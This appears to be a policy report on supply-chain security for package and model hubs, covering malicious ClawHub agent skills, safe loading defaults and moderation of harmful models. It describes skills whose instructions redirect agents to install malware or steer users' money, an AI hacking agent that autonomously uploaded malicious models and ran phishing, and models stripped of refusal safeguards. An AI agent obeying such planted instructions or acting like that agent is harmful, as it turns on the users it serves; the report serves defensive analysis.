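CRAN's volunteers examine new packages by hand, so someone would have looked at Falbel's hfhub before its first release. The volunteers mainly check that a package works and follows CRAN's rules. A volunteer reading the code may also notice a script that collects passwords, although a careful attacker can hide one.

CRAN can do this because relatively few new packages arrive each day. More than 30,000 packages a day appear on npm, according to GitHub. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take more than 300 full-time reviewers. At the same rate, the 6,500 new repositories a day on Hugging Face would need almost 70. npm instead scans every version and has a person confirm each detection before acting on it. GitHub says hundreds of newly published packages a day contain malicious code.

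ClawHub is a marketplace of add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. A skill is mostly written instructions for the agent, which can often read files and run commands with the user's permissions. At the start of February 2026, ClawHub did almost no vetting, and anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security company Koi checked 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, or 12 percent. Of these, 335 included instructions to install a fake "prerequisite", which on Apple computers was a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency. By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The share had fallen to about 8 percent because the marketplace had grown faster than the number of malicious skills.

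A few accounts published most of the malicious skills. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* describes attackers who registered as developers and uploaded skills in bulk. The security company Acronis separately counted 575 malicious skills from 13 accounts, two of which had published 533, according to Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills*.

Securing the logins would not have helped, because the attackers owned the accounts. A person reading the skills would have noticed the same odd prerequisite repeatedly. Banning two accounts would then have removed 93 percent of the 575 malicious skills Acronis found. Reviewing only each account's first few skills and any sudden burst of uploads would have taken a small fraction of the work needed to review everything.

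OpenClaw chose instead to scan skills, and announced that VirusTotal would examine every one. According to The Hacker News (2026), ClawHub automatically approves a skill if the scan finds it harmless, adds a warning if it looks suspicious and blocks it if it is malicious. It also rescans every active skill daily.

This removed the earlier attacks, but Unit 42 still found five harmful skills available between February and May. One contained the same Apple malware as before, followed by 22 megabytes of filler, apparently added because many scanners skip large files. Two others used the fake prerequisite that researchers had already described in February.

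The remaining two skills had no malware to detect. Money-radar offered financial advice and told the agent always to use links that paid the skill's publisher. Letssendit had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in a scheme that favoured its operator. A person could see both problems by reading the instructions, but money-radar fetched its list of recommended products from the publisher's server each time it ran, so reviewing the list once would not have been enough.

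### An AI agent that published malicious models

The fake Llama model of November 24, 2026, shows how little Hugging Face requires account holders to prove. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of its findings, JFrog traced the campaign to ARTEX, a hacking tool that used a language model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to plan and carry out the work. Nobody has identified the person who gave the agent its task.

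The agent tested the malicious code on its own machine. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran, collected the machine's secrets and posted them to Hugging Face. The secrets included an OpenAI key, a database password and a list of the agent's other tasks, one of which was running a phishing server. The agent then uploaded nine malformed repositories to probe how software loads one part of a model.

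The publisher's second fake model that day, "mistral-7b-utterance", contained no weights, only malicious code, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it. The publisher's name had changed from hfusr5488184 to akashdutta1030, but the account had the same internal number. In a case like this, a host can use that number to connect the two models without proof of legal identity. It could suspend the account once it finds the first malicious upload, and attach any warning to the account number so that the warning remains after a name change.

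Human review would almost certainly have stopped both models, because some files had names such as "modeling_evil.py" and a repository without weights is not a working model. Future agents are unlikely to be so careless, and there will probably be more of them. ARTEX's author withdrew the tool on October 8, but the FBI warns that free copies and a paid edition are still in use, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026).

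The table compares how each check would probably have worked in these cases:

| Attack | Two-factor login | Proof of identity | Signed provenance | Human review of each upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Only if every release needed it | No | Yes, for users whose software required it | Probably, but npm has too many releases |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Only with staged publishing | No | No | Probably, but npm has too many releases |
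| xz, 2024 | No | Perhaps | In part | Probably not |
| ClawHub, February 2026 | No | Might have slowed it | No | Yes |
| ARTEX agent, November 2026 | No | Might have slowed it | No | Yes |

### What vetting is worth when accounts are almost free

An attacker whose account is banned only has to open another one, and automation makes that easier. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) described a campaign that used 3,501 Spaces and 1,559 GitHub repositories to advertise fake video game cheats. At least one installer contained a program that steals passwords.

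A host can limit how much a new account may upload, so that attackers need more accounts:

Accounts needed = uploads ÷ uploads allowed per account.

If each account could publish only three skills, attackers would have needed 192 accounts instead of 13 to publish the 575 malicious skills that Acronis counted. That would be a small nuisance if accounts were free. If each account cost $5, say for a phone number, they would have paid $960. The Hacker News reports that the Apple malware used in the ClawHub attacks costs $500 to $1,000 a month, so attackers who rent it could probably afford the accounts too.

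In the Qwen2 campaign, the main wallet received about $5,000, and the first 31 repositories came from seven accounts. As a rough estimate, each account would have had to cost more than $700 for the attacker to lose money, far more than a student or hobbyist would pay. The figure is lower if the later repositories came from additional accounts. Small fees and upload limits can discourage low-value spam, but they won't stop someone who earns thousands of dollars from a few repositories.

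Accounts that are easy to create also weaken checks that depend on other users. After the February attacks, ClawHub began hiding any skill reported by more than three users, and it allows each user 20 active reports. Someone with four accounts could therefore hide 20 legitimate skills.

A minimum account age, like ClawHub's one week, has a similar weakness, because an attacker can open a hundred accounts today and use them next month. It would work better to keep a new account's repositories out of search results and trending lists for three days. The ARTEX campaign lasted less than a day, and a three-day delay would give scanners and researchers time to find a malicious repository before many people saw it.

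Strict rules for new accounts make old accounts more valuable to attackers. An attacker can steal one, as in most Shai-Hulud waves, or spend years earning trust, as Tan did. A hub that tightens its rules for newcomers therefore needs to protect established publishers too. It makes sense to base that protection on popularity, because a thief who wants a large audience has to steal a popular account. Requiring a security key from the publishers of the 44,000 or so most downloaded repositories would protect nearly all downloads from most login theft.

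### The cost to newcomers and volunteers

Stricter vetting can also drive away honest publishers, many of whom have no institution behind them. By one measure in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, models from unaffiliated publishers account for more than a third of downloads. Requiring a company domain would exclude most of these publishers. Requiring a passport would deter researchers who publish under a pseudonym because their employer or government might punish them, and the hub would have to store documents that an intruder could steal.

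Volunteers may also refuse even a modest demand. In July 2022, PyPI announced that it would require two-factor authentication for maintainers of the most downloaded 1 percent of its projects. The maintainer of the atomicwrites package deleted it and uploaded it again to escape the requirement, and software that relied on the older versions stopped installing. The xz attackers succeeded partly because Collin was already overworked, so a registry that gives volunteers more work without more help could make similar attacks easier.

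These objections are strongest against proof of identity, which also helped least in the cases above. Publishers can use two-factor login and provenance under a pseudonym. PyPI made its two-factor rule easier to meet by giving out 4,000 free security keys, which Google paid for. Trusted publishing works only with the build services that a registry supports, so publishers who use another service have to switch or keep using tokens.

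A hub can also let new accounts publish immediately and restrict only how widely it promotes their uploads. A pseudonymous researcher could upload a model and share its address the same day. They would need a review only to enter the trending list, and a security key only if the model became popular. These limits would not protect anyone who followed a direct link to a malicious model. To protect those users, the hub would have to hold every newcomer's upload until someone had checked it.

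## Default settings for loading models

Scanning and vetting aim to keep malicious uploads away from users. Loading software can limit the damage from uploads that get through, because code hidden in a model file does nothing until a program runs it. Whether it runs usually depends on a default, which is what a tool or platform does when the user makes no choice.

Defaults are easy to confuse with warnings, recommendations and bans, which also influence users. A warning informs users of a danger but doesn't stop the tool from proceeding. A recommendation encourages users to change a setting but doesn't change it for them, while a ban removes the choice.

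npm's treatment of dependencies from Git repositories has gone through several of these stages. Such a dependency could run code during installation even if the developer had turned install scripts off. In February 2026, npm gained a setting that could block them. It still allowed them all, so that existing projects kept working, but GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) urged developers to switch to blocking. A later version added warnings, and since July npm has blocked Git dependencies by default. It is not a ban, because a developer who needs one can still allow it.

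Four recent changes to defaults affect whether a download can run code:

| Change | Date | What stopped working | Way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch 2.6 loads only weights | January 2025 | Models saved as complete Python objects, and some files with other data | Approve the functions needed, or turn the restriction off |
| Transformers 5.3.0 needs permission to run "kernels" from outside publishers | March 4, 2026 | Models that rely on those kernels | Set `trust_remote_code` to True |
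| PyTorch 2.11 asks before running code from an unlisted repository | March 2026 | Programs that explicitly requested the old behaviour | Mark the repository as trusted |
| npm 12 does not run dependencies' install scripts | July 2026 | Packages that compile part of their code during installation | Approve packages by name |

### Safetensors and weights-only loading

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. A file in this format has a header of at most 100 megabytes that describes the weights, followed by the weights, and contains no executable code.

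Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls safetensors the default format for distributing models on its hub. It is the default by common practice, since publishers can still upload pickle files. PyTorch's save function still writes pickle by default, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026). Hugging Face is working with PyTorch's developers to build safetensors into PyTorch.

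*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the file formats in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025. In March 2025, 44.9 percent of these repositories contained a pickle file. Repositories that offered only pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month, and those that offered both pickle and safetensors had 1.7 billion. For repositories with both, the download count does not show which file a user's software loaded.

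Among the newer repositories that Qin and colleagues examined, the share was only 9.3 percent. The difference suggests that most new publishers have moved to other formats while many older pickle models remain popular. The two studies also identified pickle files differently, but this probably explains little of the gap, because Qin and colleagues ruled out only 580 of their 10,125 suspected pickle files.

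PyTorch's maintainers took another approach and made pickle files safer to load. Weights-only loading allows a file to call only functions on a short approved list, which covers what ordinary weights need. PyTorch added it as an option in 2022 and, in version 2.4, began warning users that it would become the default. The maintainers' notice, *BC-Breaking Change* by mikaylagawarecki, explains what would fail after the switch. Files with plain weights would load as before. Users would have to approve extra functions to load files with NumPy arrays or unusual data types, and turn off the restriction to load complete saved models.

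Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular pickle-only repositories. In 219 of them (15.4 percent), at least one model called a function outside the approved list. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

Some libraries turn off this restriction for their users. Flair, a library for analysing text, has a model with more than 1 million downloads that finds names in English sentences. The model needs functions that PyTorch does not approve, so Flair's loading function turns off weights-only loading. A researcher who uses Flair with its default settings therefore loads the file without the protection that PyTorch's default would provide.

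### Custom code in Transformers

Transformers is Hugging Face's library for loading and running models. It includes code for many model designs, but the publisher of a new design often has to supply extra Python files. The `trust_remote_code` setting, which is off by default, controls whether Transformers may run them. When a user turns it on, the publisher's code has the same access to the computer as any other program the user runs.

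Relatively few models need the setting that allows custom code to run. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74 percent. Some of these models are famous, such as DeepSeek-R1, which the study uses as its example of loading a model with the setting turned on.

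This default guards against risks that the usual scanners can miss. The researchers ran ClamAV, PickleScan and two other scanners on the repositories with custom code. None reported anything in the code that can run during loading, because they mainly inspect model files. Other tools flagged many instances of careless programming but no clear malware. With the setting off, the custom code doesn't run, so users don't need to know which of the 36,697 repositories are safe.

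Users who turn this setting on may not understand what they are allowing. Siddiq and colleagues read about 600 online discussions of it and a similar setting in PyTorch. Many users thought it only let the library read a model's descriptive data, and others confused it with fixing a model to one revision. The study included only people who discussed the settings, often because something had gone wrong, so it cannot show how common these mistakes are among all users.

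To avoid the setting, some developers copied the repository and edited its files, or altered Transformers itself. Reading the copied code carefully may make them safer, but a developer who only edits it until the model loads still runs a stranger's code and also misses the publisher's later fixes.

At least some people who downloaded the fake model qwen2-tiny had turned on `trust_remote_code`, since its cryptocurrency miner could not run otherwise. Leaving this setting off by default does not protect someone who follows a publisher's instructions to turn it on.

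### The flaw reported in June 2026

In June 2026, news sites reported a flaw in Transformers that let a malicious model run code on the user's computer. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* explains that the attack worked even with `trust_remote_code` off, the safe default, and gave no warning.

The flaw involved kernels, small pieces of code that speed up a model's calculations. Transformers could download them from the hub as separate packages. An attacker could publish a package and name it in a model's settings file, and Transformers would download and run it without checking `trust_remote_code`, even if the model file itself was harmless.

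The attack worked only if the user had also installed an optional package called kernels. According to *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026), this package is not enabled by default but is common on computers that run models on graphics cards. Someone with a basic installation of Transformers was therefore not exposed, but a company with a large model server might well have been.

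Sources disagree about which versions had the flaw. *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), the record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists every version before 5.3.0. Pluto Security traced the flaw to a change in version 4.56.0, released on August 29, 2025. This narrower range is more convincing because Pluto Security identified the code that introduced the flaw.

Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions before the fix. That overstates the exposure, since the optional package was downloaded only about 1.7 million times in the same period. Neither figure is a count of computers. Pluto Security demonstrated the attack but does not report anyone else using it.

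Hugging Face released the fix on March 4, 2026, within ten days of the report. The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability in one line about kernels, without describing its severity. A public advisory followed on May 24, 81 days after the fix. Almost three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23 percent of weekly downloads. Some of those users might have upgraded sooner if they had known why upgrading mattered.

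Researchers have found similar flaws in other safe settings:

- In June 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) described another way past `trust_remote_code`. When Transformers loaded a type of image model called LightGlue, it took the setting from the model's own file and ignored the user's choice. An attacker could therefore give their own model permission to run code.
- In April 2025, a flaw in PyTorch allowed a malicious file to run code even with weights-only loading turned on, according to Pluto Security.
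- Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* describes a later PyTorch flaw that could let a malicious file corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0, but Debian's page still lists the older versions in two of its releases as vulnerable.

### Install scripts in npm

An npm package can include a script that runs during installation. Until July 2026, npm ran these scripts for every package a developer installed and for all of their dependencies. *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) argues that very few packages need install scripts, mostly those that compile code written in C or C++. It also describes an attack on axios, a popular package, in which the attacker added a dependency whose install script put a remote-control program on the developer's computer.

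GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) gave developers about a month to prepare. They could install their projects with an earlier version, see which scripts npm 12 would block and approve the ones they trusted. npm saves the approvals in the project's settings, so a team can share them. The new default arrived with npm 12, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced.

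Other installation tools made the change earlier. According to Stéphane Robert's blog, version 10 of pnpm, an alternative to npm, stopped running dependencies' scripts by default in January 2025, eighteen months before npm did. npm's maintainers could therefore see that developers were able to work without automatic scripts before they changed npm's default.

Blocking install scripts does not make a malicious package safe to use, because the package can still act when the developer's program loads it. GitHub explains that attackers prefer install scripts because they don't have to wait for the package to be loaded. Blocking the scripts gives researchers more time to find the malware and protects developers who install a package but never run it.

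The new default also applies only to people who upgrade. The August wave of Shai-Hulud began less than four weeks after npm 12 came out, so it is weak evidence of how well the change works.

### A test of restricted loading

Weights-only loading uses the same approved list for almost every model. PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate list for each library:

1. It reads the source code of the library that the model belongs to, such as Flair.
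2. It works out which classes and functions a normal model from that library needs, and puts them on the approved list.
3. When a user loads a model, PickleBall replaces the usual pickle loader and allows only what is on the list.
4. If the file asks for anything else, PickleBall supplies an empty stand-in. Loading continues unless something tries to use the stand-in, in which case PickleBall stops with an error.

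The last step helps with harmless models that contain leftovers from training, such as the location of an old results folder. These leftovers may refer to unapproved code that the model never uses.

The researchers tested PickleBall on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones from 16 libraries. Both PickleBall and weights-only loading blocked all 84 malicious models. PickleBall loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8 percent), compared with 157 (62.3 percent) for weights-only loading. The failures came from only a few libraries:

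| Library | Harmless models | Loaded by weights-only loading | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO (two versions) | 63 | 0 | 19 |
| Flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 11 other libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |

YOLO, a family of image-detection models, accounts for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. Excluding YOLO, PickleBall loaded 182 of 189 harmless models, or 96 percent. Many YOLO files refer to the same piece of code by different names, and PickleBall did not recognise the shorter ones. YOLO's maintainers could probably fix much of this by using consistent names, at least in new models.

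The researchers chose libraries that add their own features to models, which makes loading harder, so the 79.8 percent is not an estimate for the whole hub. Weights-only loading failed on 37.7 percent of the harmless models in this test, but on 15.4 percent of the repositories in their larger survey.

PickleBall's perfect score against malicious models also calls for some caution. The 84 files used functions that a model has no reason to call, and PickleBall blocks such functions. A more careful attacker might combine approved functions to do something harmful. The researchers know of no such attack, but PickleBall was new, so attackers had no reason to try one.

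PickleBall added 2.6 percent to loading time on average. Making a list took between 9 and 30 seconds per library, and maintainers would need to repeat this only when they changed the library's code. For five of the 16 libraries, the researchers first had to edit the source code by hand because their analysis tool could not read all of it. This editing would be a larger obstacle than the added loading time if maintainers of hundreds of libraries had to do it.

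### The argument for safe defaults

The case for making the safe setting the default has three premises:

1. Most users keep the default.
2. A safe default exists at a tolerable cost.
3. People who need an exception can still get one.

If all three are true, a safe default protects most users while leaving the others free to choose differently.

It is plausible that most users keep the default loading settings, but none of these studies counted how many people change them. The slow move to the fixed version of Transformers suggests that many users don't act on security problems, although some may not have heard about this one. Pickle-only repositories get 400 million downloads a month, which shows that publishers have not replaced many of their old files. These downloads are not evidence that users chose pickle, because the repositories offered no other format.

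A safe default protects users only if they actually get it. Even if all of Flair's users keep their settings, they may still load files without protection. PyTorch's change therefore doesn't protect everyone who has version 2.6 or later.

**A safe default exists, and its drawbacks are tolerable.** This is clearly true for plain weights, since both safetensors and weights-only loading handle them. A delay of 2.6 percent is also hardly noticeable. The larger drawback is that some models do not load, and their share varies widely by library. All 76 models tested for sentence_transformers, a library for comparing texts, loaded with either method, but PickleBall rejected more than two-thirds of the YOLO models. PickleBall is ready to be the default for many libraries, but not yet for YOLO.

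Users who need an exception to a default restriction can get one, but some exceptions allow much more than the user needs. A PyTorch user whose file needs one extra function can either approve that function or turn off the restriction and let the file call any function. Turning it off takes less effort, so many people will presumably do that. npm's approvals are narrower because they name individual packages.

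`trust_remote_code` would be safer if each permission covered only one repository at one commit. A user who turned it on for DeepSeek-R1 would then have to decide again whether to allow the code if DeepSeek changed it. Currently, a user who requests the main version and leaves the setting on will run whatever code the publisher adds later.

Pluto Security objects that a safe default can give false confidence. Companies wrote policies forbidding `trust_remote_code` and concluded that loading any model was safe. Pluto Security recommends treating every model as if it could run code, and loading it in an isolated environment without passwords or open internet access.

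Isolating model loading is good advice for companies, but a student with a laptop is unlikely to follow it. Any pickle file could run code on that laptop unless the default settings prevent it. A safe default means an attacker first needs a flaw like the one in Transformers, and developers can fix such flaws. Companies should therefore both isolate model loading and keep the safe defaults.

### Who can change which default

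No single organisation controls all the defaults between a publisher and a user. The deployer, meaning the person or company that puts the model to use, can override most of them:

| Default | Who sets it | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Format of a newly saved model | Maintainers of the library that saves it | The publisher |
| Functions that a pickle file may call | PyTorch's maintainers | Libraries built on PyTorch, and the deployer |
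| Whether a repository's own code may run | Transformers' maintainers | The deployer |
| Which files a download tool fetches | The tool's maintainers, often the host | The deployer |
| Access to passwords and the internet during loading | The deployer | The deployer |

Hugging Face has unusual influence because it both runs the hub and maintains Transformers. GitHub is in a similar position with npm, since it controls both the registry and the standard installation tool. But Hugging Face cannot change PyTorch's save function by itself, and it cannot stop a library such as Flair from turning off PyTorch's protection, although it could label models whose usual library does so.

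Siddiq and colleagues found no documented automatic scanning on three other model hubs, ModelScope, OpenCSG and PyTorch Hub, as of October 2025. Users of these hubs depend even more on the defaults of the loading software. This is an argument for improving the defaults in PyTorch and Transformers first, because they apply wherever a model comes from.

### Refusing, hiding or labelling pickle files

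A hub could refuse pickle files, hide them unless a user requests them, or label them. Hugging Face already labels them. This breaks nothing, but people whose programs download the model for them do not see the label.

Refusing all pickle files would protect users but break a lot of software. In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle files. Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel had published more than 500 pickle-only models. These companies could convert their models, but an academic who published one five years ago and has since changed jobs may never do so.

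A hub could instead refuse only new pickle files, after a period of warnings like the one npm gave. This would affect about 9 percent of new popular repositories, by Qin and colleagues' count. Some of the affected publishers would need an exception because their models contain more than weights.

Where a repository has both safetensors and pickle files, hiding the pickle file is the better choice. The download tool could fetch the safetensors file and skip the pickle file unless the user requested it. Publishers often keep the pickle file only for older software, and users of that software could still get it by changing one setting. This would affect repositories that together receive 1.7 billion downloads a month, and every model would remain available.

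The hub could make a safetensors copy of any model that exists only as pickle. In the survey by Kellas and colleagues, 84.6 percent of popular pickle-only repositories called only functions that PyTorch approves, so most of them probably contain little besides weights and would be easy to convert. The hub should load the original in an isolated environment, check that the copy gives the same outputs, and keep the original for researchers who need to repeat earlier work.

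The remaining models are the hardest to protect, and some will not work with a restricted loader either. One PyAnnote model in the PickleBall test failed because it needed code that the library no longer uses. A hub could keep such models available but require users to request the pickle file explicitly. It could also recommend loading the file on a machine with no passwords or private data.

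## Models made or altered to cause harm

Some models harm people who never download them, and safe loading settings don't protect those people. Suppose a publisher uploads an add-on that makes an image generator produce nude pictures of a particular actress. The file is in safetensors format, the description is accurate and the account belongs to the person who made the model. Users get what they wanted, but the actress has no account on the hub and may not know that the model exists.

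This model would pass every check described so far. To act against it, a host has to judge how people will use it, which is harder than finding out what a file does to a computer.

### Models as content and as tools

Rules against malware are fairly easy to write because nobody wants a file that steals their passwords. Rules for models that produce insults, nude pictures or attack code are harder to write, because these models don't harm the people who use them and some users may have a good reason to want them. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, explain this difficulty by noting that a model is both content and a tool.

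A model is **content** to the extent that people can extract its training material. GPT-J, an open language model, memorised at least 1 percent of its training data. If a model returns an illegal image or a private document on request, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed copy of that material, and the host can apply its existing rules for it.

A model is a tool to the extent that people use it to make something new. Rules about content don't settle how to treat such a model, because the harmful picture doesn't exist until someone requests it. A model can also do more harm than a single picture, since it can produce any number of them.

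Gorwa and Veale describe three things that a host could judge about a tool:

| What the host judges | Evidence it needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The model's name, description and sample outputs | Publishers can hide the purpose |
| Actual misuse | Reports that connect a harm to the model | The harm has already happened |
| Potential use | Tests of what the model can do | Almost any capable model could do harm |

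The same model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Stable Diffusion passes a test of intended use because its developer released it for making pictures of all kinds. It fails a test of actual misuse because people have made sexual images of real people with it. Few hosts would accept a strict rule on potential use, since it would remove Stable Diffusion and most other good image generators. Intended use is the easiest to check, but the check relies on what publishers choose to write.

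### GPT-4chan

In 2022, the YouTuber and machine learning researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan message board notorious for far-right hate. As a prank, he let a chatbot based on the new model, GPT-4chan, post on the same board. It posted more than 30,000 times before he shut it off.

Kilcher also uploaded GPT-4chan to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in the browser. A graduate student tested it four times with harmless tweets. One reply was only a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

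Hugging Face had no content policy that covered a model like GPT-4chan. Three days after Kilcher uploaded it, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment inappropriate but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the browser demo and one-click deployment. The staff later blocked all access. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers could have used GPT-4chan to study or detect hate speech. The staff replied that they had found no licence or access rule that would limit the model to research.

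This case was easier than most because Kilcher had published a video of the misuse, so Hugging Face did not need to predict what people might do with the model or trace an anonymous post back to it.

The company published a content policy that August, but it gave no rules for models. Since June 2023, one list of restrictions has covered models, datasets and comments. Gorwa and Veale note that some entries concern what a model was "designed" to do and others concern the harm it causes, so staff have a lot of discretion.

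That freedom can also lead to removals that are hard to defend. In 2023, Hugging Face removed a model that appears to have let users make recordings of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. Its staff cited the licence of the underlying software, which prohibited political use. Hugging Face later said the rightsholder had requested the removal, and it is unclear whether there was official pressure. In many countries, people would regard such recordings as ordinary satire.

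### GitHub's policy on exploit code

The closest precedent in ordinary software is exploit code, programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Attackers use exploits, as do security teams testing their own networks. GitHub hosts Metasploit, a widely used collection of exploits. One of them, EternalBlue, targets the Windows flaws exploited in the WannaCry ransomware attack.

In March 2021, GitHub removed a researcher's exploit for four flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server program. Hacking groups were already using those flaws in attacks. Security researchers normally publish exploits once a fix is available, and many objected to the removal, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub then proposed to remove malware tools that supported "ongoing and active attacks".

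After consulting users, GitHub adopted a narrower policy. It acts when attackers use its servers to deliver malware during an attack. It can then block automated downloads, so attackers can't deliver the malware as easily, while still letting researchers and others download the code manually.

This policy would be only partly useful for models. An attacker who has downloaded a model can run it on their own machine, so the host can't interrupt the attack by cutting off delivery. A model that can find new flaws also stays dangerous for longer than an exploit for a known flaw, which becomes less dangerous as people install the fix.

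The case for hosting exploits also depends on their value to defenders. A model that makes nude pictures of one actress has no comparable value, and GitHub has treated such tools more strictly than exploits. In 2019, it disabled copies of DeepNude, a program that undressed women in photographs, but several copies were still on the site in late 2023.

### Image models of real people

Most models of this kind are LoRAs, small add-on files that teach a general image generator a particular face or style. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models intended to produce images of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai, the hub for image models. Users had downloaded the 35,000 models nearly 15 million times since November 2022. The people depicted ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

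The researchers first collected every Civitai model with the tag "Celebrity". They then hand-labelled 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models from Civitai and Hugging Face, using each model's name and description. Of 2,000 models of real people that they examined more closely, 96 percent depicted women, and nothing suggested that the women had consented to this. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images.

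The study measures what publishers disclosed about their models. Many descriptions signalled a sexual purpose even though Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people. Other publishers probably did not disclose such a purpose, so the true share of models made for sexual use is likely higher than the descriptions suggest.

The study is less informative about victims who are not famous, because its hand-labelled sample left out Civitai models with fewer than 250 downloads and Hugging Face models with fewer than 10 a month. A model of a classmate or a former partner might have only one user, who may never publish it. Making such a model takes as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

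In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the company cited pressure from payment processors as well as new laws. Payment processors have unusual power over a hub that earns money from its users, because it can't easily operate without them. Hugging Face, which has large corporate investors and customers, is probably less exposed to this pressure.

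Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models under the new rule. That is well above the number Hawkins and colleagues counted, perhaps because some models lacked the "Celebrity" tag and others were newer.

Civitai had given publishers a short notice period, and its users organised on Discord to save the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that they had uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face by July. The copies had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name did not find them. Users went to a separate website, where they could enter a model's old name, address or fingerprint and get a link to the copy.

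The reporter found the copies using a spreadsheet from Wagner and Cetinic that listed the deleted models and their fingerprints. Hugging Face could presumably have used the same list to block exact copies at upload. Uploaders can avoid a match by changing the file slightly, but some would not bother.

Hugging Face mostly acted on individual reports. In *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the news site Transformer describes sending the company links to models it had found. Some had explicit file names that made their purpose obvious. Hugging Face removed some of the models but did not ban the few accounts that had uploaded much of the collection. A spokesperson asked people to report any content that broke the rules. Almost a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that most of those accounts still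 existed, though some or all of their content was gone.

Hugging Face's policy prohibits sexual content made without consent, but 404 Media found no explicit rule against models that recreate a real person's likeness. A LoRA called "Test model" is not itself sexual content, and it produces such content only when a user requests it. Two of the copied models depicted Vladimir Putin and could be used for satire. A rule requiring consent for models of private individuals, with an exception for satire of public figures, would be clearer than the current one. Hugging Face would still need a way to identify the person depicted by a model with a generic name.

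Users do not always need to download these models. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that some Spaces run image tools that undress people.

### Language models without safeguards

Developers train most language models to refuse certain requests, such as help with fraud. A safeguard-stripped model is one that someone has altered to stop it from refusing. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" and "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

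Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 repositories in an earlier search. That search also used broader terms, such as "roleplay", so the higher number does not mean that such models have become rarer. Both counts miss models that have lost their safeguards but carry no label.

Sokhansanj also tested 20 altered models on harmful requests, including some for election disinformation and instructions for crimes. The altered models complied with 80.0 percent of the requests on average, compared with 19.2 percent for unaltered models. Small models sometimes complied as often as much larger ones.

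A model that complies with harmful requests may still lack the ability to fulfill them. A small model, for example, may readily write attack code that does not work. A host that wants to prevent serious harm should therefore check what the underlying model can do as well as whether someone has removed its safeguards.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026, the company removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The altered version's publisher had labelled it "abliterated for offensive cyber". The same publisher still offered another altered version of the model, which users could download after accepting some conditions. Other publishers' models also stayed up, including one described as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Hugging Face did not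 explain to Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model and left the others.

If the label was the reason, publishers can satisfy the policy by renaming the model. A version called "unrestricted" may be just as good at writing malware as one called "offensive". Banning the label still makes the model harder to find for someone looking for an attack tool, but it does little against people who already know what "abliterated" means.

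Critics of these models worry most about how many people can now get them. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, says that open models are almost as good as the best closed ones, so anyone can have that ability "regardless of intent". Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but worries that Hugging Face also supplies the altered models to everyone else.

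Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the tool Heretic, calls the safeguards it removes "censorship". Weidmann argues that removing them only turns a model into "an answering machine" and does not determine what people do with the answers. Andrew Arditi, a researcher whose 2024 work helped make this kind of alteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about it.

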